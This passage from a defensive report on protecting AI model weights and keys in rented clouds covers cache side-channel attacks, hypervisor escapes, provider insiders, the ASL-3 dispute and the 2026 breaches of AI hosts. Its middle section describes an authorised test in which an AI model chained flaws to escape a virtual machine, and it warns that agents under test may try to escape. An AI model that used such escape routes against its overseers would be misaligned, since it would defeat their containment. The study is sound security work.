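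Google had an undisclosed defence that made the readings less reliable. At about one byte per second, roughly 95 per cent of the bytes were correct on Amazon's machines and 50 per cent on Google's. The errors slowed the attack, but the attackers could still tell when they had copied an RSA key correctly, because the key is built from two prime numbers and a large number with a mistake in it is almost never prime. Amazon had a different defence, which put customers' data out of the attack's reach.

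The team reported the attack to Google and Amazon in May 2025 and published it in August. Both companies patched the code that the team had exploited. Google also introduced Address Space Isolation, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's address table until the hypervisor needs it, on its vulnerable processors. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi told Amazon's customers that their data was not at risk on Nitro, the system that runs its virtual machines, and that they did not need to do anything.

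The experiment supports Amazon's claim for this attack but did not fully test the design. Amazon did not tell the researchers exactly which memory it removes, and they did not check whether fragments of customers' data remain elsewhere, such as in areas that hold data on its way to a disk. Hertogh and colleagues urged Amazon to publish the details. They also warned that the hypervisor's own data, which the attack could still read, can help an intruder exploit other flaws.

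The two results are an argument against repairing such flaws one at a time. Software looks up list entries after a check so often that no tool can reliably find every dangerous case. Fully preventing L1TF on old processors would mean turning off their support for the hypervisor's address table, which would make them too slow for commercial use. Researchers also keep finding related flaws in other processors, including one in AMD chips in 2025. Amazon's approach does not require knowing about each flaw in advance, but it protects only the memory Amazon has chosen to remove.

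### VMScape

In another 2025 experiment, researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, attacked the way processors use a record of a program's earlier choices to guess the next ones. They found that some processors did not fully separate a virtual machine's entries in this record from the host's, so a virtual machine could influence the processor's guesses while the host was running QEMU. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs* lists the affected processors as AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake.

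The attack, called VMScape, read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. It found and copied a disk-encryption key within about 18 minutes (1,092 seconds), according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. SC Media, a security news site, reports that 98.7 per cent of the readings were correct but only 43 per cent of attempts succeeded. If attempts fail independently, an attacker would need between two and three on average.

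The security firm Kaspersky explained that earlier studies of such attacks had assumed the attacker already had malicious software on the host. VMScape needed only a virtual machine and worked against unmodified software with default settings. But the researchers demonstrated it on a standard combination of KVM and QEMU, whereas the Amsterdam researchers used a live commercial cloud. QEMU usually runs as a separate process for each virtual machine, so the demonstration is better evidence that an attacker can steal the host's secrets than that they can read all of a neighbour's memory.

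The researchers disclosed the problem in June 2025, and Linux developers released patches that clear the processor's record when it switches from a virtual machine to a program such as QEMU. Intel had already published suitable protections, and its *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that Intel engineers helped apply them in Linux. The patches go on the host, so in a cloud only the provider can install them.

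### Keys are a more realistic target than weights

The speeds of these attacks limit what an attacker could take. The following times are the amount of data divided by the attack's speed, and don't account for errors or the hours spent finding the data.

| Attack | Speed | 256 bytes, the size of the web server's key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded | 1 byte per second | About 4 minutes | About 31,700 years |
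| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 8 seconds | About 990 years |

To copy one terabyte in a week, L1TF Reloaded would have to run about 1.7 million times faster. Even if the attacker could somehow use all 48 cores of Google's machine at full speed, copying a terabyte would still take about 660 years. Both experiments also read the main processor's memory, but when the weights are in use, they are in the memory of AI chips much of the time.

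An attacker who copied a small secret, such as the key that decrypts a stored checkpoint or the password of a service account that can read it, could then try to download the much larger checkpoint over an ordinary network connection at full speed. The lab's limits on outgoing traffic could still restrict that download, and its storage logs could still record it.

Short-lived credentials reduce the danger. Copying a 1,500-byte token at the rate the key leaked from Google's machine would take more than two hours, and many access tokens expire sooner. A hardware security module also keeps a key out of reach of these attacks, but it does not protect the credential of the program that uses the key.

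These speed limits do not apply to an attacker who escapes through a software flaw and takes control of the host, so an escape is the greater danger to the weights.

### New escapes in 2026

Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published an escape called Januscape in July 2026. The flaw it exploits had been in KVM for 16 years, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). It was a "use-after-free" error, in which software keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with new data, which the software then uses as if it were the original data.

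Kim said an attacker could trigger the flaw entirely from inside a virtual machine. The flaw threatens hosts that accept strangers' virtual machines and allow nested virtualization, which lets a customer run other virtual machines inside a rented one. Kim named Google's and Amazon's clouds as examples of such hosts, without reporting a break-in at either company.

Google paid $250,000 for the discovery of a flaw in KVM, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The flaw affected KVM on both Intel and AMD processors, so choosing one over the other would not have avoided it.

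Another KVM flaw, Zapscape, was in the same part of the code, which tracks memory addresses for virtual machines. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM flaw could let privileged L1 guest code escape* points out that replacing QEMU would not fix it, because the faulty code is in the host's Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A provider that has written its own substitute for QEMU still needs to keep KVM up to date.

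### AI systems that find flaws in hypervisors

AI systems can now find and exploit some of these flaws with little help. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* describes an experiment by Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits. He told a preview version of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine running the Linux system Debian 12.

The model first wrote its own program to exploit the Januscape flaw. After a host update, it combined a known flaw with one that had no catalogue number to find another route through libslirp, a component that gives virtual machines a simple network connection. After updates to QEMU and libslirp, it escaped again using three previously unknown flaws and a KVM flaw whose fix had apparently not yet reached the version of Linux in use.

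Each update closed the route the model had just used, but none removed the underlying danger. The test is less informative about the largest clouds, because Libslirp is more common on personal computers and test machines than in commercial data centres, and a large provider may have removed or replaced other components that the model attacked. AWS, for example, says it has moved much of the work of virtualization from its servers' main processors to separate hardware called Nitro Cards. The test is directly relevant to labs that run untrusted AI agents in ordinary virtual machines, since the agent itself may try to escape.

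People still guided the work in other projects. The security company Calif spent a month searching for flaws with AI models and human experts, and *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) presented an escape from QEMU and from UTM, an application for Apple devices built on QEMU. Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* describes a specially adapted AI system that found an escape flaw in VirtualBox, a hypervisor used mainly on personal computers. Cyera's demonstration crashed the hypervisor but did not take control of the host. The company said unmodified AI models had lacked the context to find the flaw.

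Who benefits from these tools depends on who can read the code. KVM and QEMU are public, so providers, labs, independent researchers and criminals can all search them. A frontier lab has an advantage because it has early access to its own strongest models. It could find and report flaws before others notice them, which could help protect its own hosts. L1TF Reloaded exploited code in public KVM, and the researchers correctly guessed that Google's and Amazon's private versions contained it too.

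A lab searching that code cannot see its provider's private changes or which patches are on the host. The source code for Microsoft's Hyper-V is not public. The provider can give an AI system the complete code, its settings and a test machine to attack. An intruder who has stolen the source code can do part of the same search, and so may be better placed than a customer to audit the hypervisor.

Customers can learn a little about the host machine from inside their own virtual machines. Before attacking, Hertogh's team used timing measurements to identify the processor and the active protections against L1TF. A lab could ask its provider for permission to repeat such tests. The tests would show whether a known protection was present, but would not find an unknown flaw in code the lab cannot read.

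Amazon has also begun to prove mathematically that part of its hypervisor is correct. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access, including the rest of the hypervisor's, to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices. Amazon has proved that no sequence of the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine lets an unauthorised party read or change its private data. Unlike an AI search, which can miss a flaw, a valid proof covers every case within its assumptions.

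The proofs assume, among other things, that the processor works correctly, which was not true in L1TF Reloaded or VMScape. They therefore address escapes through faulty software much better than leaks through faulty hardware. The component is available on machines with Graviton5, Amazon's own processor, so a lab's other machines at Amazon may not have it. Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. If labs or auditors they trust were included, they could use their own AI systems to examine code that customers have so far had to take on trust.

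### Renting the whole machine

A lab can avoid sharing servers with other cloud customers by renting dedicated hosts. It probably does so already for large training jobs, which tend to use every AI chip in a server. An attacker then can't rent a virtual machine on the same server as the lab's data, which is the starting point for both L1TF Reloaded and Januscape. Smaller systems that hold important keys are also worth putting on dedicated hosts, because an attacker only needs to share a server with one of them.

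Google and Amazon told Hertogh and colleagues that their dedicated and shared hosts use the same hardware and software and differ only in how the providers place virtual machines on them, so the hypervisor has the same flaws on both. On a dedicated host, the attack would have to begin inside one of the lab's own virtual machines, for example from a contaminated software package or an AI agent under test. If the lab runs risky experiments and sensitive services on the same host, an escape from one would expose the other. Running the two on separate hosts would block that route.

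Bare-metal machines also rule out escapes, because they have no hypervisor, but the provider still controls the hardware. According to AWS, the Nitro Cards in Amazon's servers provide "overall system control" independently of the main circuit board, and a separate security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes. The firmware needs this protection because a bare-metal customer has far more direct access to the hardware, and the machine may later go to another customer. The lab still has to trust the provider to design these parts well, clean the machine between customers and control who can send commands to the cards.

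## People inside the provider

Renting whole machines keeps other customers away from a lab's data, but the provider's staff still maintain the hardware and the software that runs it. A few might abuse the access their work requires. Others might give in to a bribe or a threat, or fall for a trick.

### What each group could do

The danger an insider poses depends on their job. The controls in the last column are common at large providers, but a newer host may lack some of them.

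| Group | What a member could do to a customer's weights | What normally stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | Remove a drive, swap a part or attach a device to a running server | Encrypted drives, cameras, badge checks and no login to the machines |
| Control-plane engineers | Change the software on the hosts, copy a disk or give an account access to storage | A second engineer's approval, access that expires and logs of every command |
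| Support staff and contractors | Open files attached to a case, reset logins or run diagnostic commands | Tools with few functions, approval for each case and recorded sessions |
| Executives | Order the others to work together, or waive a control | Staff who refuse or report the order, the law and the cost of exposure |

A technician usually doesn't know which customer's data is on a given server, so a targeted theft would also need someone who can look that up. Reading weights from a running machine's memory by tampering with the hardware takes skill and equipment, and confidential computing is meant to make it harder.

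Engineers are probably the greater danger, because they work remotely and one change to the provider's software can reach thousands of machines. Large providers therefore try not to give them permanent access. An engineer asks for access to do a particular job, a colleague approves it, and the access ends after a few hours. This works well against someone in a hurry, but a patient thief could wait for a real fault on the right machines and then make a request that looks routine.

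Support staff have narrower tools, but an intruder who took over an Okta contractor's computer in 2022 could still use those tools to open customers' tenants.

Executives rarely have logins to these systems, but they can undermine approvals by pressuring the employees who give them. Suppose each of two employees would refuse an improper request nine times in ten. If they decide independently, both will agree to only one request in a hundred. If the same manager is pressuring both, they will tend to agree or refuse together, and the second approval adds little protection.

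### Legal orders

The law may also require a provider's staff to hand over data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a valid order must produce data it possesses or controls, even if the servers are abroad. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer. If only the lab holds the decryption key, the provider can hand over the encrypted file but not readable weights. It is less clear whether a court could make a provider capture weights from a running machine.

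Governments can also put pressure on individual employees. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told the American investigative news organisation ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult "to meaningfully resist" a direct request from the security forces. A lab therefore needs to know where its provider's engineers live as well as where the servers are.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

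In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped Microsoft maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supported military operations. The department required anyone handling this data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident.

Microsoft's engineers worked all over the world. Indy Crowley, who presented the company's plans to officials, said that using only Americans would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. Microsoft instead arranged for "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to supervise the foreign engineers.

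An engineer in China would open a request for a job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall. An escort in the United States would accept the request and meet the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. The engineer had no direct access to the system, but it ran whatever the engineer had written.

The arrangement depended on how well the escort understood those commands. Insight Global, a contractor, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. One escort said they trusted the engineers but "really can't tell" whether the work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that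 escorts would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful, but he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

Microsoft pointed to its other controls. An employee in the United States reviewed requests through a process called Lockbox, and the company ran automated checks for weaknesses in new code. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the scheme, said audit logs could also reveal problems and called the remaining risk minimal. The escort was sure that someone would eventually catch a harmful update, but not that this would happen before it did damage.

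That delay could give a thief enough time to copy model weights. Copying a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a modest speed inside a data centre. Someone who reads the log the next morning can identify the thief from it, but by then it is too late to prevent the theft.

The Defense Department, which was the customer, also knew very little about the arrangement. Microsoft said it had described the escorts to the government, but John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of them. The security plan that Microsoft gave the department in 2025, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention foreign engineers. A former contractor had complained to a department hotline and to lawmakers in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency closed the case and passed the information to the agency's managers.

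The responses came quickly once the story was public:

- In July 2025, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud. It later suggested that it would do the same for other departments, including Justice, Treasury and Commerce.
- In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter to Microsoft about a "breach of trust" and an investigation into the engineers, ProPublica reported. He also ordered an outside audit, which was to include the code they had submitted, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*.
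- New Pentagon rules in September required escorts to understand the technology they supervised. Providers must also log the commands and identify both the escort and the engineer, as ProPublica explained.
- A law passed in December bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon did not answer when ProPublica asked how its two inquiries were going.

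Engineers in other countries may still do this work under escort. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had attacked the systems or stolen data, and noted that it would be difficult to know whether any had.

Microsoft introduced escorts to satisfy a rule that doesn't apply to most commercial customers. A lab that rents ordinary cloud services should therefore not assume that anyone watches a foreign engineer's session unless its contract requires it. The September rules are a useful model for such a contract, particularly the requirement that the supervisor be able to read the commands.

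### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential details of its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded documents to a personal Google Cloud account. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. They also described a network component that Google uses in its cloud products. A 2025 indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 at the trial.

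During this period, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor his company. While he was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem that he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

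The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, federal judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions remained.

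Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In the August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint reported. He sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

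Ding was disorganised and still kept copying files for almost a year, so a more careful thief might do better. Google supplies machines to Anthropic, so documents like those Ding took could help an attacker look for weaknesses in equipment that holds another lab's weights. This is an inference, and the charges did not concern any attack on a customer.

Neither case shows a provider's employee stealing a customer's model weights. Ding took his employer's own secrets, and ProPublica exposed only an opportunity for theft. The critics who accused Anthropic in 2025 of leaving itself open to its cloud providers did not cite such a theft either, though an example would have helped their argument. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a provider might miss one or keep it quiet.

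### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's protection to how dangerous the model could be. The May 2025 version included a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), under which Anthropic promised strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covered theft by criminals, terrorists, Anthropic's employees and "corporate espionage teams", among others. It did not cover theft by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by roughly ten other groups with comparable resources.

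In late 2025, critics argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise. Amazon and Google offered its Claude models in many regions and Microsoft was about to join them, so the weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. An executive at one of these companies could send a team to a machine that held the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it had prepared, and then read the weights from memory. The standard covered corporate espionage teams like this one. The critics did not think using these hosts was especially reckless, but they wanted Anthropic's policy to match its practice.

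**Would a provider steal from a partner?** An Anthropic employee doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. One critic estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He imagined a company that owed 30 per cent of its market value to having the best model and could raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points through theft. The expected gain would be 3 per cent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). If the chance of getting caught were 10 per cent, the theft would be worthwhile unless exposure cost the company more than 30 per cent of its value. If the chance were 50 per cent, that threshold would fall to 6 per cent.

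The calculation depends heavily on the chance of detection, which nobody outside the providers can estimate well. It also leaves out the risk to the executives themselves. Another participant replied that the theft would be a serious crime that could send them to prison, and that no sane company would treat it as an ordinary business decision. The critic answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests when it had less to gain.

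Defenders of the providers said that in a well-designed cloud, being able to enter the building doesn't give staff access to customers' data. Amazon says its Nitro system offers no way in even for its most senior operators, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Others pointed out that the big providers already run classified systems for the US government, so they must know how to guard against their own staff.

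The critics replied that Claude also runs in ordinary data centres, which may lack the protections of the classified ones. They also distinguished between an employee who misuses the provider's tools and a team that opens a running server with its managers' consent. Amazon's design and NCC Group's review are good evidence against the first danger but weaker evidence against the second. Anthropic had published a paper on what a data centre would need to keep a model secret from its operator, and the critics took this as a sign that current sites fell short. The escort case weakens the argument from government contracts, since Microsoft formally met a strict customer's rules by using supervisors who often could not judge the work.

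In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude insiders working for a state and "sophisticated insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. These insiders are the best placed to steal the weights. The standard still covered basic insiders, who have neither kind of access.

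The text did not make clear whether someone at another company could be an insider. Anthropic's employee at first said that the change put the critics' scenario out of scope. The critics said that everyone they had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. They also noted that the policy dealt separately with models hosted by partners, requiring Anthropic to document how these would meet the standard. By their estimate, including the providers' people would raise the number of excluded insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Anthropic's employee replied that he did not think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

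The policy referred to access to *systems* that process weights, but the employee said he had meant people with authorised access to the *weights*. He did not know why the text said something else. On his reading, a technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to see the weights is within the standard after all. He believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls.

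The critics were right that the wording was unclear, since even someone at Anthropic who knew the policy well read it differently from its text. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke its promise, because that depends on what a technician or a team under orders could do at the cloud providers it actually uses. Anthropic said it applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, but it would not discuss particular partners.

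The employee said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the 2025 definitions may no longer reflect what it promises about its providers' staff.

### Other labs' frameworks

At Google DeepMind and Meta, most of the people who maintain the machines work for the same company as the researchers. That company can vet and monitor them directly and does not have to decide whether they count as insiders. It still has to catch the dishonest ones, as the Ding case shows. Meta has much the same problem as Anthropic on the capacity it rents.

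In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework linked its recommended protections to RAND's five-level security scale. RAND's third level is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, and the higher levels states. Outsiders can compare a lab's practice with this detailed standard, but a lab that rents its machines would need to apply it to the provider's staff as well as its own.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework describes security mainly through practices, such as giving people only the access they need and having outsiders audit the controls. This avoids a dispute over who counts as an insider, but readers can't tell which of a provider's employees OpenAI expects to be able to stop. A lab could make this clear by stating separately whether it claims to withstand a provider's technicians, engineers, support staff and executives.

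## Breaches at Oracle Cloud and smaller AI hosts

Frontier labs also rent from Oracle and from much younger companies. In 2025, someone offered to sell data from Oracle's old login servers. In autumn 2026, intruders broke into more than a dozen smaller platforms that host AI software.

### Oracle's old login servers

In March 2025, a seller using the name rose87168 advertised six million records on a criminal forum and said they came from Oracle Cloud's login servers. The seller claimed the records covered more than 140,000 tenants and included encrypted passwords and files of secret keys. As proof, the seller pointed to an internet archive's copy of a text file they had placed on one of the servers.

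Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud and said the published credentials did not belong to that service. But several customers told the news site BleepingComputer that samples of the data were genuine. The security firm CloudSEK suspected that the intruder had used a flaw from 2021 in Oracle's login software. If so, Oracle had left one of its own servers without a patch it had given its customers years earlier.

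In April, Oracle wrote to customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers. It said the servers had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud, and that the passwords on them were unusable because they were encrypted or hashed (scrambled in a way that can't be directly reversed). The researcher Kevin Beaumont accused Oracle of wordplay, because it had renamed its older service Oracle Classic and so could deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud". Although Oracle called the servers obsolete, Bloomberg reported that some of the stolen logins dated from 2024.

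In a statement reproduced in *CISA Weighs in on Oracle Cloud Compromise*, CISA said the scope and impact were unconfirmed but warned organisations that the stolen credentials might work elsewhere.

An employee may have used the same password on a newer system, or a programmer may have written a key into a script years ago. CISA warned that such embedded credentials are hard to find and can give an intruder long-term access. Hashing only slows down a thief, who can hash millions of likely passwords on a private computer and look for matches. Stolen key files could be worse if other systems still trust the keys, as Microsoft's services still trusted a 2016 signing key in 2023. CISA advised organisations to reset affected passwords, search their code for embedded credentials and watch the login records of administrators and service accounts.

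Labs that rent from Oracle presumably use its current cloud, but they would still need to check whether any of their staff or programs had an account on the old servers.

### The breaches of October and November 2026

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine hosts and developer tools that had disclosed incidents in October. Their employer, Wiz, had expanded the list to 15 names by mid-November, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz found no single flaw behind the attacks and too little evidence to blame them all on one group.

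The hosts disclosed very different amounts. Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, published two notices, which David (2026) compares in *Fireworks AI Breach*. Railway, which runs customers' applications, published a long incident report. Northflank, a similar host, gave its instructions in status updates, which menow.fr summarises in *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation*. NVIDIA's Brev, which provides remote machines for developers, sent customers a letter, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The entries for Andromeda and Lightning AI in the table below come from Wiz's list, which gives little more than a date for each.

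| Host | Date in 2026 | What the intruder reached | What customers had to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 and 24 October | Account and billing records; for some customers also stored keys, datasets and incomplete model weights | Keys stored with Fireworks or issued to it, where affected |
| Andromeda | 9 October | Not listed; the company spoke of an "industry-wide attack" | Not listed |
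| Lightning AI | 15 October | Not listed; the company traced the attack to credentials | Not listed |
| Railway | 20–21 October | Stored keys and settings of up to 100,000 workspaces; 1,852 users' tokens for linked accounts | All stored keys, as a precaution for every customer |
| Northflank | 30 October | Possibly all stored keys and settings | All of them |
| NVIDIA Brev | 4–20 October | Possibly SSH keys, which allow remote logins to customers' machines | Nothing; NVIDIA replaced the SSH keys |

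NVIDIA found no evidence that anyone had misused the Brev keys, but it did not say how the intruder got in or whether customers' data was affected. The activity had lasted 16 days.

### Why the intruders wanted stored keys

A program on a rented host usually needs keys to other services, such as a database or an AI model. Developers store these keys with the host as environment variables, which are named values that the host passes to the program when it starts. According to Read and McCarthy, all the public reports described intruders searching for these variables, particularly ones that gave access to AI models.

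A host must be able to decrypt such keys because it has to give the program the real key. It can't store only a hash, as a website does with passwords, because a hash can only be used to check whether a password matches. An intruder who takes over the part of the host that decrypts keys can read those of many customers at once.

Vercel, another hosting company, reduces this danger by letting customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back. An intruder who entered some of Vercel's systems in April 2026 could read unmarked variables, but Vercel found no evidence of access to the marked ones (Muncaster, 2026, *Vercel Confirms Cyber Incident*). The running program still receives the key, so an intruder who controlled that program could copy it.

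Keys to AI models are also easy to sell. Running models on someone else's account, or reselling access to it, is known as LLMjacking. OpenCode, a coding tool, was an attractive target because its console held users' keys for several AI companies. After an attack on 16 October, some users found charges of more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock recommended using a separate key for each project and setting a spending cap at the AI provider.

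Read and McCarthy followed two stolen company keys that worked on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. The test program's request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but a later request to Opus 5.5 succeeded. Over the next few days, the program sent 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked.

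Heavy use of the first key began after four days. Over 30 hours, someone sent about 800,000 requests, or roughly seven a second, and about 90 per cent succeeded. The key allowed requests to run in any of Amazon's regions. This spread the load, so Amazon's rate limits stopped only about 6 per cent of them. The second key had tighter restrictions and was hardly used for seven days. A single address then sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and Infobae reports that more than a million succeeded. Wiz estimated that the use of the two keys was worth over $100,000 at list prices.

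Either company could have avoided nearly all of this cost by replacing its key within three days. Google's security researchers reported larger losses at some other organisations, with charges of over $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

Railway estimated the misuse of its customers' AI keys at $740,000. Amazon and Google began giving refunds, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were reviewing claims one by one, and Anthropic was still discussing the matter when Railway published its report. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI companies, refused refunds under its terms of service. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not refund.

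These thefts may harm labs beyond leaving them with unpaid bills. OpenCode and another platform, CommandCode, said their attackers wanted the keys for distillation, which means training one model on a large number of another model's answers. Railway suspected the same but had not established who ended up using the keys. Distillation doesn't require the weights, and requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a paying customer. A breach at a small host can therefore help someone imitate a lab's model even if the lab has never used that host.

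### From one file to Railway's customers

Railway's build machines turn customers' code into runnable programs, and several builds share one virtual machine. On 20 October, an intruder used a previously unknown flaw to get partly past the barrier between customers' builds and read files on the shared machine, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. One file contained a credential that the build machines used to log in to other internal systems.

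The credential was meant for narrow tasks, such as storing finished programs. The intruder tried it on various systems until Railway's internal workflow system accepted it. From that system, the intruder obtained the histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code. The intruder found a badly configured trust setting in the code and used it to obtain temporary cloud credentials. With these, the intruder reached a machine that held another credential, which could decrypt customers' variables.

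Railway's intruder read the company's code, found the next weakness in it and used it, all within about 26 hours. When Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft's code repositories, by contrast, nobody could say whether the stolen code would help in a later attack. Railway described a "contest of agent speed", in which the intruder's AI agents searched for new routes while Railway's engineers tried to close them. Railway believes the intruder used AI models with their safety restrictions removed but has not published its evidence.

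The database records show that the intruder searched for variables with the same names as AI providers' keys and preferred customers who had stored many variables. Inc. Russia reports that Railway found no evidence that the intruder had downloaded customers' code repositories or entered their databases. The figure of 100,000 workspaces is an upper limit, equal to 1.85 per cent of the total.

Railway nevertheless asked every customer to replace their keys, and it suspended deployments during the investigation. The suspension froze customers' websites and applications, according to UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*. Customers also had to get the issuer to cancel each old key, because it would keep working even after they changed the value stored at Railway.

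Disabling the key may not remove an intruder at once. menow.fr's *Railway* summarises the company's advice that a program may keep using a short-lived Google Cloud token for up to an hour after someone disables the key behind it. Disabling the whole service account is faster but also stops the customer's own programs. Customers also had to search their cloud records for accounts or machines the intruder might have created.

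Zeabur, another host, had suffered a similar attack in August. *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) traces it to a flaw in one customer's public service. The attacker crossed four internal boundaries, reached Zeabur's Amazon account and read part of its main database, including customers' keys for outside services. After another incident in October, Zeabur announced that it would close, so its customers had to find a new host as well as replace their keys.

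### From Fireworks to Notion

Fireworks noticed on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, the company reported access to keys that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. It had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or live requests.

The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that ran Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider suffered a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the attacker entered those machines and started an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. In its notice of 9 November, Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells access to AI models, but did not explain how anyone had obtained the internal credentials.

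Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks in two ways. Fireworks ran openly available models for Notion's AI features, and it sorted users' conversations into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) sets out what happened next:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about the unauthorised access. At first, it seemed to involve only artificial test data.
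- The next morning, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the files it had stored there.
- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have taken real customer records.
- On 8 November, Notion had a confirmed list of what was lost, including transcripts of users' conversations with its AI. It began telling customers the next day.

Notion learned of its own confirmed loss six days after it first learned of the intrusion. If the attackers took the transcripts on 24 October, Notion learned of the intrusion nine days after the theft and of its loss after 15 days. Disconnecting the systems quickly could prevent further theft, but deleting the files could not remove the copies the attackers already had.

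The breach affected less than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts did not identify the user or the workspace, but they contained everything people had typed. Anyone who had pasted a password or key into a conversation therefore had to replace it.

Fireworks said it had found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its model-running service, which by default does not keep them (Yang, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Notion's loss doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the stolen conversations seem to have come from files Notion stored for the sorting jobs, not from live requests. A promise not to keep live requests doesn't cover files a customer uploads for other purposes, so a lab would need to ask about both.

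### What happened to Uber and Cursor

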